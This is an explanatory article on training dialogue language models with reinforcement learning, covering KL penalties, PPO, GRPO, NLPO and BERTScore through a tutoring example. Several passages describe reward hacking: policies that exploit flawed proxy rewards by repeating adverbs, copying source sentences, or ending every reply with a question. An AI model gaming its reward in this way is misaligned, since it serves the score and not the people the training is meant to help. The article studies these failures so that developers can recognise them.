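# Reinforcement Learning for Steering Language-Model Dialogue, and the Drift that Rewards Cause

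## What it means to train a dialogue model on a reward

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) that could come next. It writes a reply by drawing one token from those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a system acts, receives a number called a reward for what it did, and changes so that actions with high rewards become more likely. Developers use reinforcement learning to steer how a language model converses, for instance as a teacher, a counsellor or a negotiator. The target behaviour is what they want the model to do in conversation. Most of the method's problems come from differences between the behaviour that the reward favours and the target behaviour.

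Suppose a pupil adds 1/3 and 2/4 by adding the numerators and adding the denominators, gets 3/7, and asks a tutoring program whether that is right. In a dataset of real lessons, a teacher answered the same question by asking whether the pupil could first cut two cakes, one for each fraction, into slices of the same size. The teacher's answer is the reference reply.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the teacher's reply. At each position in the reply, training raises the probability of the teacher's next token, given the pupil's message and the reply so far. A question about common denominators might have helped the pupil just as much, but this example doesn't train the model to ask it.

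In reward training, the model writes the replies itself. Suppose it writes three: one states that the answer is 5/6, one says only "Nearly!", and one asks what both fractions would look like in twelfths. A scorer gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. Training makes the question more likely because it scored above the average of 0.5, and makes the other two replies less likely because they scored below it. Nobody had to write the best reply in advance, and the model also receives a signal about what to avoid, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts among the main differences from imitation. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes imitation as copying good behaviour without stating what makes it good, and reward training as trying to recover the objective behind that behaviour and then optimise it.

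Some reasons for training on a reward are specific to dialogue. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, argued that purely supervised training cannot correct the mistakes a model makes when it generates its own text, and that long dialogues make the model more likely to reach situations its examples never covered. In practice developers use both methods, starting with imitation, because a reward can only act on replies the model produces. If a tutoring model never asks the pupil a question, the scorer has no questions to reward.

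### The policy, the reference model and the distance between them

The model in training, seen as a rule that gives each possible next token a probability, is the policy. The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy as it stood before reward training began. (It has nothing to do with the reference reply, which a person wrote.) Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from it. Write π for the policy's probabilities and ρ for the reference model's:

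KL(π ‖ ρ) = Σ π(token) × ln [ π(token) / ρ(token) ]

Suppose the tutor's reply can begin with only two tokens, "What", which opens a question, and "The", which opens "The answer is 5/6". The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. After some training, the policy gives "What" 0.9 and "The" 0.1. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.529 − 0.161, which is about 0.37 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Identical probabilities would give zero. If the reference model had given "What" only 0.01, the same final policy would have a divergence of 3.8 nats, so shifting probability to tokens that were unlikely at the start increases the divergence far more than shifting it among likely ones. The divergence doesn't measure whether the replies have improved, and a policy that gave "The" 0.9 instead would have the same divergence of 0.37 nats.

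The probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum of theirs. Ziegler and colleagues let their policies move 6 nats from the reference model in one task and 10 in another, for continuations of 24 tokens. That averages roughly 0.25 and 0.42 nats per token, about the size of the shift in the example.

They held the policy near those distances with a KL penalty, a deduction from the reward that grows as the policy departs from the reference model. For a prompt x and a reply y with score r, training maximised

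R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × ln [ π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) ]

where β sets the weight of the deduction. The policy that maximises this on average has a known form: it is proportional to ρ(y | x) × e^(r/β), the reference model's own probabilities reweighted by the score. In the tutoring example, let "What" score 1 and "The" score 0. With β at 1, the best policy gives "What" a probability of 0.73; with β at 0.455, it gives 0.9; with β at 0.1, more than 0.9999. The reward is the same in all three cases. How much of the reference model survives depends on β.

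### Generation as a decision process

Reinforcement learning needs a state, an action and a point at which an episode ends. Chaudhari and colleagues map text generation onto these terms. The state is the prompt and every token written so far. The action is the next token, which the policy draws from a vocabulary of perhaps 32,000. Adding that token to the text always produces the same next state. This makes the setting simpler than a robot's, where a slippery floor can change the result of an action, but the enormous number of possible states makes it harder in another respect.

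An episode can be one reply or a whole conversation. The choice matters a good deal for a tutor, because only a whole conversation allows a score that depends on what the pupil does after a hint. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses single replies: the system presents a prompt, the model answers, and the episode ends with a score. Nothing the model writes affects the next prompt. If the episode is a whole conversation, the pupil's answer enters the state, and the policy no longer determines what comes next. During training, that answer must come from a person or from a simulated user, which is a language model that plays the other speaker, and this makes training more expensive.

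In both versions, the score usually comes only at the end of the reply. People rarely judge half a sentence, as Chaudhari and colleagues point out, so reward models learn from and score complete replies. A forty-token reply therefore gets a single score, which doesn't show how much each token contributed. The algorithm has to estimate this itself, and training needs more samples.

### Where the score comes from, and what can go wrong with it

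Developers have taken the score from three sources. The first is the similarity between the generated reply and a reference reply. BLEU measures this by counting shared words and short phrases, and BERTScore by matching numerical representations of tokens. The second is a reward model, a neural network trained on human or machine judgements to predict how good a new reply is. The third is a task outcome that someone can check after the exchange, such as whether a pupil gets the next sum right.

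All of these are proxy rewards. Training maximises them in place of the target behaviour, which they measure only in part. For example, Ouyang and colleagues had labellers put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because those were what the researchers really cared about. Learned scores are also based on a tiny fraction of possible replies. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^135 possible thirty-token replies, and people can judge only some tens of thousands. Chaudhari and colleagues attribute much reward hacking to this limited coverage, because the reward model gives wrong values to text unlike anything in its training data, and the policy produces such text as it changes.

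Four terms describe the consequences, and writers often use them loosely. Reward-driven drift, the broadest term, is any unintended change in the model's wording, meaning or conduct caused by reward training. Language drift is reward-driven drift away from ordinary human language. Overoptimisation is continuing to train after true quality has started to fall while the proxy reward still rises. Reward hacking is obtaining high reward by exploiting a flaw in the proxy.

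These terms overlap but are not synonyms. A tutor model might end every message with a question because its reward model overrates questions. That is reward hacking and reward-driven drift, but it is not language drift, because the English is still good. It is also overoptimisation only if pupils have begun to learn less as the score has risen. If the reward instead checks only for the correct fraction, the tutor's grammar may decay because the score doesn't depend on it. That is language drift but not reward hacking, since bad grammar doesn't raise the score. Nor is every departure from the reference model a fault. Developers train on a reward in order to change the model, and KL divergence measures intended and unintended changes together.

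### From simulated speakers to InstructGPT

Engineers had applied reinforcement learning to dialogue since the late 1990s, mostly in systems for narrow tasks, with hand-built templates and few choices. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) applied it to a neural network that could generate any reply. They wanted to fix two problems with networks trained to imitate film subtitles. The networks answered "I don't know" to almost everything, since that reply is common and fits almost anywhere, and when two of them talked to each other, they soon fell into a loop.

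To remedy this, they had two simulated speakers talk for up to five turns and rewarded each turn on three measures. Ease of answering was high when a separate network gave low probability to eight stock dull replies as the next turn. Information flow was the negative logarithm of the cosine similarity between the internal representations of a speaker's current and previous turns, so it was lower when the two were alike. Semantic coherence was high when the reply was probable given the preceding turns and the preceding turn was probable given the reply. The weights were 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, respectively.

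Judges compared the reward-trained model with its starting point, a strong baseline built to give replies with high mutual information with the message. The reward-trained model did only slightly better on single replies, winning 40 per cent of comparisons and losing 36. On whole conversations, which were simulated with no human participants, it won 72 per cent and lost 12. The simulated conversations also grew longer, from 3.40 turns on average to 4.48. This is weaker evidence, because a conversation counted as over when a speaker gave a stock dull reply, and the reward had discouraged those replies.

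The reward compared each turn only with the same speaker's previous one, and some dialogues settled into longer cycles in which the speakers kept asking each other's name and age. Li and colleagues conceded that a hand-made reward "can't possibly cover the crucial aspects that define an ideal conversation", and that ideally the reward would come from people. They also noticed that their model scored lower than the baseline on BLEU, which measures similarity to reference replies (1.28 against 1.44), even though the judges had preferred their model.

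*Proximal Policy Optimization and its Dynamic Version for Sequence Generation* (Tuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) used a form of BLEU as the reward for a chit-chat bot, a small recurrent network trained on film subtitles. It was an early use in dialogue of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much each update can gain from changing the policy. Imitation alone scored 9.62 on BLEU-2, which counts matching single words and pairs. REINFORCE, a simpler method that raises the probability of well-scored actions, reached 14.29, PPO 14.12, and the paper's own variant of PPO 14.73. Standard PPO therefore scored no better than REINFORCE, and the score was the one that training had maximised. The stronger argument for PPO was its stability. In a toy counting task with several correct answers, REINFORCE put nearly all its probability on one of them, while PPO stayed much closer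 to the true distribution. This matters for small talk because it also has many right answers, so a method that settles on one suits it poorly.

Ziegler and colleagues replaced the formula with human choices. Labellers picked the best of four continuations of a passage of fiction, and the researchers trained a reward model on those choices. They then used PPO with a KL penalty to train a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, against the reward model. Five thousand comparisons were enough to produce a model whose cheerful continuations labellers preferred to the original model's 88 per cent of the time. Labellers also preferred them 77 per cent of the time to continuations from a model trained with a ready-made sentiment classifier as its reward, which is decent evidence that human choices gave a better proxy than the classifier did.

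The same experiments showed that a policy learns whatever its reward favours, and that a KL penalty can keep its text close to ordinary language but can't correct a wrong reward. Without the penalty, the policy wrote strings of repeated adverbs and exclamation marks. On summaries, where labellers could quickly check for copying, it learned to copy whole sentences from the article. One night a coding error reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty. The reversed reward favoured whatever labellers had rated worst, while the reversed penalty still kept the text close to natural language, so by morning the model was producing fluent, sexually explicit text from innocent openings.

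Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI made this a general method when they built InstructGPT. About forty contractors wrote example answers to some 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning. They also ranked between four and nine outputs for each of 33,000 prompts to train a reward model. PPO then trained the policy on 31,000 further prompts, with a KL penalty at every token. Labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and when the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time. Scores fell on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, but the team recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the updates. Only 8.4 per cent of the prompts were chat, and each episode was a single reply, so the experiment is much better evidence about following instructions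 than about holding a conversation.

ChatGPT followed in late 2022, and OpenAI said it was trained with the same methods. According to Lambert, training on human preferences had become one of several stages by 2026. Developers also reward correct answers that a program can check, such as those in mathematics, and many now combine the skills of specialised models by using them to train a single student model on text that the student generates. Preference training is still the main way developers shape tone, format and manner, and it still relies on noisy data and a proxy for the true objective.

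## How proximal policy optimisation updates a dialogue model

PPO uses the score for a finished reply to slightly change the probability of each token in that reply. The policy writes replies to a batch of prompts, and a scorer rates them. The training program then uses the batch to adjust the policy's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its probabilities, and the adjusted policy writes the next batch. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) developed the method in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* for simulated robots and video games. They wanted to save data by adjusting the policy several times from each batch, without changing it so much that its performance collapsed.

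Each adjustment follows the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the average reward J fastest. The average reward for a prompt x is the sum, over all possible replies y, of π(y | x) × R(x, y). Since the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm,

∇J = average over sampled replies of R(x, y) × ∇ ln π(y | x)

The program can estimate this average from replies the policy has written, and it never has to differentiate the score. A count of shared phrases or a person's rating can therefore serve as a reward, although neither has a gradient. The gradient also splits into one term per token, because the tokens' log-probabilities add up:

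∇J = average of Σ A_t × ∇ ln π(y_t | s_t)

Here s_t is the prompt plus the reply so far. The advantage A_t, which replaces the whole reward, is how much better a token turned out than the value estimate predicted. Subtracting the value estimate makes the gradient computed from a limited batch much less noisy. It leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the value estimate doesn't depend on the chosen token and the probabilities of all possible tokens must add up to one.

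### The networks in memory

PPO needs four networks when a reward model supplies the score. The policy generates the replies. The reference model computes the probability it would have assigned to each token in those replies. The reward model scores each finished reply, though a formula such as BLEU can take its place. The value network predicts, before each token, how much reward the rest of the reply will bring. Training changes the policy and the value network, while the other two stay frozen.

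The value network is usually a copy of a language model, altered to output one number at each position instead of a probability for every token. Developers disagree about which model to copy, and Lambert warns that the choice can greatly affect performance. According to Lambert, InstructGPT's value network started as a copy of the reward model, which was already trained to score replies. Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, copied theirs from the starting language model and gave it a random final layer.

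The program also records the log-probability that the policy gave each token when it wrote the batch. The policy at that point is called the old policy. Each batch has its own old policy, while the reference model stays the same throughout training. PPO needs only these log-probabilities from the old policy, so it doesn't need a fifth network.

### From one score to a reward for each token

Developers usually cap the length of a reply, and reward models score truncated replies unpredictably. Lambert proposes scoring only the replies that the policy finishes within the cap and giving the rest a fixed penalty.

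The program then subtracts the KL penalty token by token. With T tokens in the reply, the rewards are

r_t = −β × ln [ π_old(y_t | s_t) / ρ(y_t | s_t) ] for every token before the last

r_T = score − β × ln [ π_old(y_T | s_T) / ρ(y_T | s_T) ] for the last

These add up to the penalised reward R(x, y) for the whole reply. On average over the tokens the policy samples, the deduction is β times the KL divergence, which is never negative. A single token can still add a small bonus if the policy gives it a lower probability than the reference model does.

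Suppose the tutor replies "Try using twelfths", with each word counting as one token. The reply scores 0.72 and β is 0.1. The log-probability gaps to the reference model are 0.2, 0 and 0.5, so the policy gives "Try" about 1.22 times the reference model's probability, "using" the same probability, and "twelfths" about 1.65 times. Multiplying each gap by β gives deductions of 0.02, 0 and 0.05.

The return from a token is the reward it receives plus all the rewards that follow it in the reply:

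G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

The discount factor γ, which shrinks later rewards when it is below 1, is 1 here. The value network predicted returns of 0.60 before "Try", 0.62 before "using" and 0.70 before "twelfths".

| Token | Gap to reference model | Reward | Return | Value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try | 0.2 | −0.02 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| using | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
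| twelfths | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.70 | −0.03 |

"Twelfths" has a negative advantage only because of the KL penalty. The reply's score of 0.72 was above the predicted 0.70, but the deduction of 0.05 took the return below that prediction. The update will therefore make "twelfths" slightly less likely in this position.

### How much to trust the value network

The advantages in the table are simply returns minus values. PPO normally uses a more general formula, which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, analysed for walking robots. It begins with the change in expected reward at each token:

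δ_t = r_t + γ V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

V is the value network's prediction, and it counts as zero once the reply has ended. The advantage is a weighted sum of these changes from the current token onwards:

A_t = δ_t + γλ δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + …

In the example, the changes are 0 for "Try", 0.08 for "using" and −0.03 for "twelfths". When λ is 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and the formula gives the advantages in the table. When λ is 0, each token's advantage is its own change, so "Try" has an advantage of 0 and "using" has 0.08, because the predicted return rose from 0.62 to 0.70 after the policy wrote "using". When λ is 0.95, a common default for language models, the advantages are about 0.049, 0.052 and −0.03.

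A higher λ makes the estimate depend more on what happened in the rest of the reply, including which tokens the policy happened to draw, while a lower λ makes it depend more on the value network's predictions, which may be wrong. In their 2015 paper, Schulman and colleagues treat wrong predictions as the more serious danger. More samples will average out the noise from token sampling, but the bias from wrong predictions can lead training to a poor policy however much data it has.

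Many programs then rescale the advantages so that their average across the batch is zero and their standard deviation is one. This keeps the size of the updates steady, but it can also reverse the direction of an update. In a batch whose average advantage was 0.06, for example, the positive advantage of "Try" would become negative.

### The clipped objective

After the first adjustment, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the batch. The program corrects for this with the probability ratio

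w_t = π(y_t | s_t) / π_old(y_t | s_t)

If the old policy gave a token a probability of 0.10 and the current policy gives it 0.13, the ratio is 1.3. The token appeared about 10 times in every 100 samples but would now appear 13 times, so each appearance should count 1.3 times as much.

Maximising w_t × A_t alone would be dangerous. For a token with a positive advantage, this product goes on growing as the token becomes more likely, so repeated adjustments could push its probability very high on the evidence of one batch. In the robot experiments of Schulman and colleagues, training without any limit averaged −0.39 on a scale where a random policy scored 0 and the best result on each task scored 1. PPO instead maximises

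L = average over tokens of min [ w_t A_t , clip(w_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A_t ]

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest endpoint. With ε at 0.2, ratios above 1.2 count as 1.2 and ratios below 0.8 count as 0.8.

Suppose after a few adjustments "Try" has a ratio of 1.3. Its unclipped term is 1.3 × 0.05 = 0.065, and its clipped term is 1.2 × 0.05 = 0.060. The minimum is 0.060, which a further small change in the policy would not alter, so the gradient is zero. "Twelfths" also has a ratio of 1.3. Its unclipped term is 1.3 × −0.03 = −0.039, and its clipped term is 1.2 × −0.03 = −0.036. The minimum is now the unclipped term, which still depends on the policy, so the gradient is not zero and lowers the token's probability.

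The difference is that "Try" had a positive advantage, and its probability has already risen by more than the 20 per cent that PPO rewards. "Twelfths" had a negative advantage, so its probability should have fallen, but it rose instead. This can happen because all tokens depend on the same parameters, so an update that makes one token more likely can also raise the probability of another. Clipping "twelfths" as well would remove the gradient that lowers its probability. At a ratio of 0.7, "twelfths" would lose its gradient and "Try" would keep it.

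Clipping removes the incentive to move a ratio past the limit but doesn't prevent it from moving. One large adjustment can take a ratio well past 1.2, and gradients from other tokens can push it further. The limit is also proportional, which makes it tighter for rare tokens. A token with a probability of 0.8 can rise to 0.96 before clipping stops it, but one with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. If each batch raised the probability exactly to the limit, a tutor that opened with a question 1 per cent of the time would need about 22 batches to reach 50 per cent. Lambert describes a later variant, DAPO, that sets a higher upper limit for this reason.

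Clipping with ε at 0.2 achieved an average score of 0.82 in the simulated robot experiments. Schulman and colleagues also tried penalising the KL divergence between the old and new policies, and the best version of this penalty averaged 0.74. Both averages come from seven tasks with three runs each and very small networks, so they are weak evidence about language models.

The last job in the training step is to refit the value network by reducing its squared error:

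L_V = average over tokens of [ V(s_t) − target_t ]²

With λ at 1, the targets are the returns, so the predictions in the example move from 0.60, 0.62 and 0.70 towards 0.65, 0.67 and 0.67. With a lower λ, each target is the advantage plus the old prediction. If the policy and the value network share parameters, the program maximises a combined objective, L − c₁L_V + c₂S, where the constants c₁ and c₂ weight the second and third terms. Here S is the entropy of the policy, which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many tokens. The entropy term discourages the policy from settling on one wording too soon.

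### Why a single score is a noisy signal

A forty-token reply from the tutor might open with a useful question, end with a wrong sum and score 0.2. If every token receives the same signal, training makes both the question and the wrong sum less likely. Another reply with the same opening and a correct ending might score 1.0, which would make the question more likely. These errors average out over thousands of replies, but one batch may contain only a few replies that share an opening. If all forty tokens contributed equally and independently to the score, each would account for only a fortieth of the score's variation.

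*LLM Post-Training* (Kumar, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) describes this feedback as sparse, subjective and delayed. Schulman and colleagues (2015) explain that the noise grows with length because the effect of each action is mixed up with the effects of the actions before and after it. Whole conversations should be harder still, because the pupil's answers also affect the outcome.

The value network helps only to the extent that it can predict the score from an unfinished reply. It can credit the tutor's opening question if it has learnt that replies with such openings tend to score well. Otherwise its prediction barely changes until near the end of the reply, and the early tokens' advantages are mostly noise.

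Discounting reduces the influence of the final score on early tokens. Ramamurthy and colleagues tested this in 2022 by training a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 to continue film reviews positively, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.95, PPO reached a sentiment score of 0.602 and a perplexity of 33.8. Without discounting, the sentiment score was 0.651 and the perplexity 41.0. Perplexity is higher when a language model assigns the text a lower probability, so it is a rough measure of unnatural wording. They considered the sentiment scores about the same and concluded that discounting kept the language more natural. But the model had scored 0.489 before this training, so its sentiment score improved by about 40 per cent more without discounting than with it, and some of the extra perplexity may be a result of that larger improvement.

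Discounting probably also contributes to the difference, because it strengthens the KL penalty relative to the final score, especially near the start of a reply. With γ at 0.95, the final score has only 13.5 per cent of its weight at the first token of a forty-token reply, while the KL deduction for that token arrives immediately and keeps its full weight.

According to Lambert, almost all training on human preferences now sets γ to 1, because the score applies to the whole reply and there is no principled reason to count its early tokens less. The tutor example supports this, since whether the tutor asks a question or gives away the answer can depend on its first word. Lambert expects that discounting may become useful again for systems that take a series of separate actions, such as searching the web and running code. A long tutoring conversation is partly similar, because each hint is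 a separate decision with its own consequences.

Ramamurthy and colleagues also found that training often broke down if they left dropout on. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. This probably causes trouble because PPO compares probabilities computed at two different times. If different parts are off each time, the ratio moves away from 1 even though the policy hasn't changed. Large training systems now face a similar problem because they often generate replies with one program and compute updates with another. Lambert notes that the two can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical parameters. Developers correct for this with a second ratio, between the two programs' probabilities, and cap it, for instance at 2, so that no single token dominates an update.

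Ramamurthy and colleagues found that a policy could earn high rewards in training but low ones in testing if the method of picking tokens changed between the two, particularly in translation. Picking tokens at random according to their probabilities produces different text from always picking the most likely token, and training improves only the kind of text that it scores.

### NLPO: masking unlikely tokens

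Most reinforcement-learning algorithms for discrete actions are designed to choose among far fewer options than a language model's vocabulary contains. GPT-2 chooses among about 50,000 tokens at every position. Ramamurthy and colleagues suspected that having so many options was a main cause of unstable training, so they developed natural language policy optimisation (NLPO) to reduce the number. NLPO is PPO plus a second copy of the policy, which determines which tokens are available.

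At each position, this masking policy ranks all tokens by probability and keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to more than a threshold p. The program sets the current policy's probability for every other token to zero, and the current policy draws from the tokens that remain. Suppose p is 0.9 and the masking policy gives "What" 0.5, "The" 0.3, "Let" 0.12, "Nearly" 0.05 and all other tokens a combined 0.03. The first three add up to 0.92, so "Nearly" and the other tokens are excluded. If the current policy originally gave those three 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, it draws them with probabilities of about 0.67, 0.22 and 0.11.

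The rest of the training step is the same as in PPO: the program scores the replies, subtracts the KL penalty, estimates advantages, maximises the clipped objective and refits the value network. After every μ updates, it replaces the masking policy with a fresh copy of the current one. The mask therefore reflects what the policy has learnt, with a delay, while the reference model stays fixed. Ramamurthy and colleagues hoped that the mask would contain more information about the task than the reference model and so restrain the policy more usefully.

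On the film reviews, NLPO scored 0.611 for sentiment against PPO's 0.602, at practically the same perplexity of 33.8. Tighter masks gave lower scores, 0.588 with p at 0.5 and 0.579 with p at 0.1, and slightly lower perplexity. Across the five tasks that people rated, NLPO did better than PPO when both followed supervised fine-tuning, which is stronger support for the method than the small gain on film reviews. The mask did not replace the KL penalty, since perplexity rose above 41 without the penalty.

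A mask can also rule out behaviour the designers want. If a tutor's probability of opening with a question is small enough, the mask excludes the question and the reward cannot reinforce it. Ramamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that a poor starting policy will mask the wrong tokens. Some later work tries to protect rare tokens instead of removing them. CISPO, for example, limits how much a token's ratio can amplify its update but, unlike PPO's clipping, never reduces the token's gradient to zero. Lambert's comparison of the main algorithms includes CISPO but not NLPO.

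### REINFORCE and the group-relative methods

REINFORCE, the older method that PPO built on, updates the parameters after each reply by

θ ← θ + α (G − b) Σ ∇ ln π(y_t | s_t)

where G is the reply's total reward, b is a baseline and α sets the size of the step. There is no clipping and no value network, and every token in the reply receives the same signal. The baseline can be a running average of past rewards. Kumar and colleagues describe a variant, self-critical sequence training, that uses the score of the model's own most likely reply. If that reply scored 0.60 and a sampled one scored 0.72, training would reinforce every token of the sampled reply by 0.12 before any KL penalty.

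Another way to get a baseline is to sample several replies to the same prompt. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) takes each reply's score and subtracts the average score of the others. The tutor's three earlier replies scored 0.2 for giving the answer, 0.3 for "Nearly!" and 1.0 for the question about twelfths. Their RLOO advantages are −0.45, −0.30 and 0.75.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for training on mathematics, also compares replies within a group. For reply i in a group of K,

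A_i = (score_i − mean of the group's scores) / standard deviation of the group's scores

The mean of the tutor's scores is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.356, so the advantages are −0.84, −0.56 and 1.40. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and maximises

J = (1/K) Σ_i (1/|y_i|) Σ_t { min [ w_{i,t} A_i , clip(w_{i,t}, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A_i ] − β KL(π ‖ ρ) }

where |y_i| is the number of tokens in reply i. The KL penalty is now a separate term in the objective instead of a deduction from the reward. This means that it no longer affects the advantages, as it did for "twelfths".

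| Method | Baseline for the score | Signal within one reply | Clipping | Value network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | Running average or similar | Same for every token | No | No |
| RLOO | Average of the other replies | Same for every token | No | No |
| PPO | Value prediction at each token | Varies by token | Yes | Yes |
| GRPO | Average of the whole group | Same for every token | Yes | No |

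GRPO has no value network, so it needs less memory, and developers avoid a prediction problem that, according to Lambert, still lacks established best practices. But the policy has to generate more replies per prompt, and those replies have to differ in quality. If they all score the same, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from them.

Dividing by the standard deviation exaggerates small differences when the scores are nearly equal. Replies that scored 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 would get advantages of about −1.22, 0 and 1.22, almost as large as those of the three very different tutoring replies. A program that checks sums rarely produces such close scores, but similarity measures and reward models do so constantly, and a difference of 0.01 is often noise. Dr. GRPO, a later version, drops the division, so its advantages differ from RLOO's only by a constant factor.

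GRPO introduces another bias by averaging over each reply's length, which gives each token in a short reply more influence than each token in a long one. Lambert calculates per-token gradients of 0.25 and 0.14 for replies of four and seven tokens with equal advantages. A long, rambling answer with a negative advantage therefore receives a weaker correction per token than a short one.

### Which algorithm developers use now

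In 2022, Ramamurthy and colleagues left REINFORCE out of their experiments because they regarded PPO as strictly better. That view has weakened. PPO's clipping protects a policy that is learning from scratch, but a language model already writes competently when this training begins, and the KL penalty already restrains it. Developers also often update the model only once per batch, so the current policy is identical to the old one, every ratio is 1, and clipping has no effect. Lambert considers the difference between PPO and REINFORCE far less important for language models than for systems trained from scratch. This fits the almost equal BLEU scores that Tuan and colleagues reported for the two methods in 2018.

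The number of adjustments per batch varies. DAPO makes sixteen. The Allen Institute for AI made four with PPO when training the smaller models in its Tülu 3 family, but only one for the largest, a 405-billion-parameter model, to keep training stable.

The published recipes for general assistants also use different algorithms. InstructGPT and Tülu 3 used PPO, and DeepSeek used GRPO for its V3 and R1 models. Cohere trained Command A with a method that can learn from replies written by other policies. GRPO has worked best on tasks where a program can check the answers. In these tasks, it is natural to sample many attempts at one problem, and a correct attempt is easy to distinguish from the rest.

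Neither GRPO nor PPO consistently performs better in direct comparisons. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-hop Reasoning via Early Knowledge Alignment*, used each method to train a question-answering system that searches for documents. The system's average F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, was 43.8 with GRPO and 46.2 with PPO. When they gave it relevant documents before it began to reason, GRPO scored higher, at 55.4 against 53.9. The task was factual search, so these results are weak evidence about which method makes a better tutor or counsellor.

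For dialogue, the choice between PPO and GRPO probably depends on episode length. If an episode is one reply, the policy can generate eight answers to the same message with little compute, and a group-relative method gets a good baseline without a value network. If an episode is a whole conversation, a group of eight needs eight conversations, each with its own simulated user. These diverge after the first turn, so their final scores show which conversation went best but not which hint helped. A value network could in principle identify the hint, because its prediction would rise after the pupil's answer showed that the hint had worked, but this depends on how well it predicts the outcome of a half-finished lesson. The case for GRPO in long conversations therefore rests more on its lower computing requirements than on evidence that it produces better dialogue.

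## How BERTScore is calculated and which replies it favours

BERTScore measures how closely a generated reply resembles the reference reply. It can serve as the reward for PPO or GRPO without first collecting human judgements, because the network that makes the comparison has already been trained. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) designed it to evaluate machine translations and image captions, and to give credit to a correct sentence even if its wording differed from that of the human-written reference.

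### From tokens to a score

BERTScore uses BERT, a language model that Google trained to fill in hidden words, or a related model. The model converts each token of a text into a long list of numbers called an embedding. The embedding is contextual, meaning it depends on the surrounding words, so "right" has different embeddings in "that's right" and "turn right". For English, Zhang and colleagues recommend RoBERTa-large, a 24-layer relative of BERT. They take the embeddings from the layer whose scores best matched human ratings in an earlier translation contest.

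The similarity of two tokens is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

It is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Suppose the teacher's reply in the dataset is "Use twelfths here" and the policy writes "Use sixths", which would work just as well for adding 1/3 and 2/4. Count each word as one token, and let the cosines be as follows (the numbers are invented):

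| Reference token | Cosine with "Use" | Cosine with "sixths" | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| twelfths | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| here | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The two occurrences of "Use" have a cosine below 1 because their contexts differ. Write x for the reference reply and y for the generated one. Recall is the average best match of the reference tokens, and precision is the average best match of the generated tokens:

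Recall = (1/|x|) Σ over tokens in x of the highest cosine with any token in y

Precision = (1/|y|) Σ over tokens in y of the highest cosine with any token in x

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6) / 3, or 0.767. The best matches for the generated words "Use" and "sixths" score 0.9 and 0.8, so precision is their mean, 0.85. F1, which combines recall and precision and is the usual BERTScore, is 0.806.

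BERTScore's matching is greedy, so each token is paired with its best match even if another token already has the same match. In the example, both "Use" and "here" match the generated "Use". The formula has no term for word order, so word order can affect the score only by changing the embeddings. The calculation also leaves out the pupil's message, so a reply scores well if it resembles what the teacher wrote, whether or not it answers the pupil.

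### Rare words and rescaling

A match on "twelfths" means more than a match on "here", because far fewer replies contain it. Zhang and colleagues therefore offer an optional weight for each token, its inverse document frequency (idf):

idf(w) = −ln (share of reference texts that contain w)

Suppose "use" occurs in 20 per cent of the teachers' replies, "twelfths" in 0.5 per cent and "here" in 30 per cent. Their weights are 1.61, 5.30 and 1.20, so "twelfths" accounts for about two thirds of the total weight, and weighting raises the recall from 0.767 to 0.790.

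In Zhang and colleagues' original experiments, this weighting sometimes helped slightly with translations and sometimes didn't help at all, and they left it out of their later translation experiments. With captions, it raised the correlation between recall and human ratings from 0.888 to 0.917. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes the broader claim that the weighting further improves the score's agreement with human judgements.

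Raw scores also occupy a narrow range, because even unrelated sentences have fairly similar embeddings. To make the numbers easier to read, Zhang and colleagues made a million pairs of random sentences for each language and model, averaged the pairs' scores to get a baseline b, and rescaled:

rescaled score = (score − b) / (1 − b)

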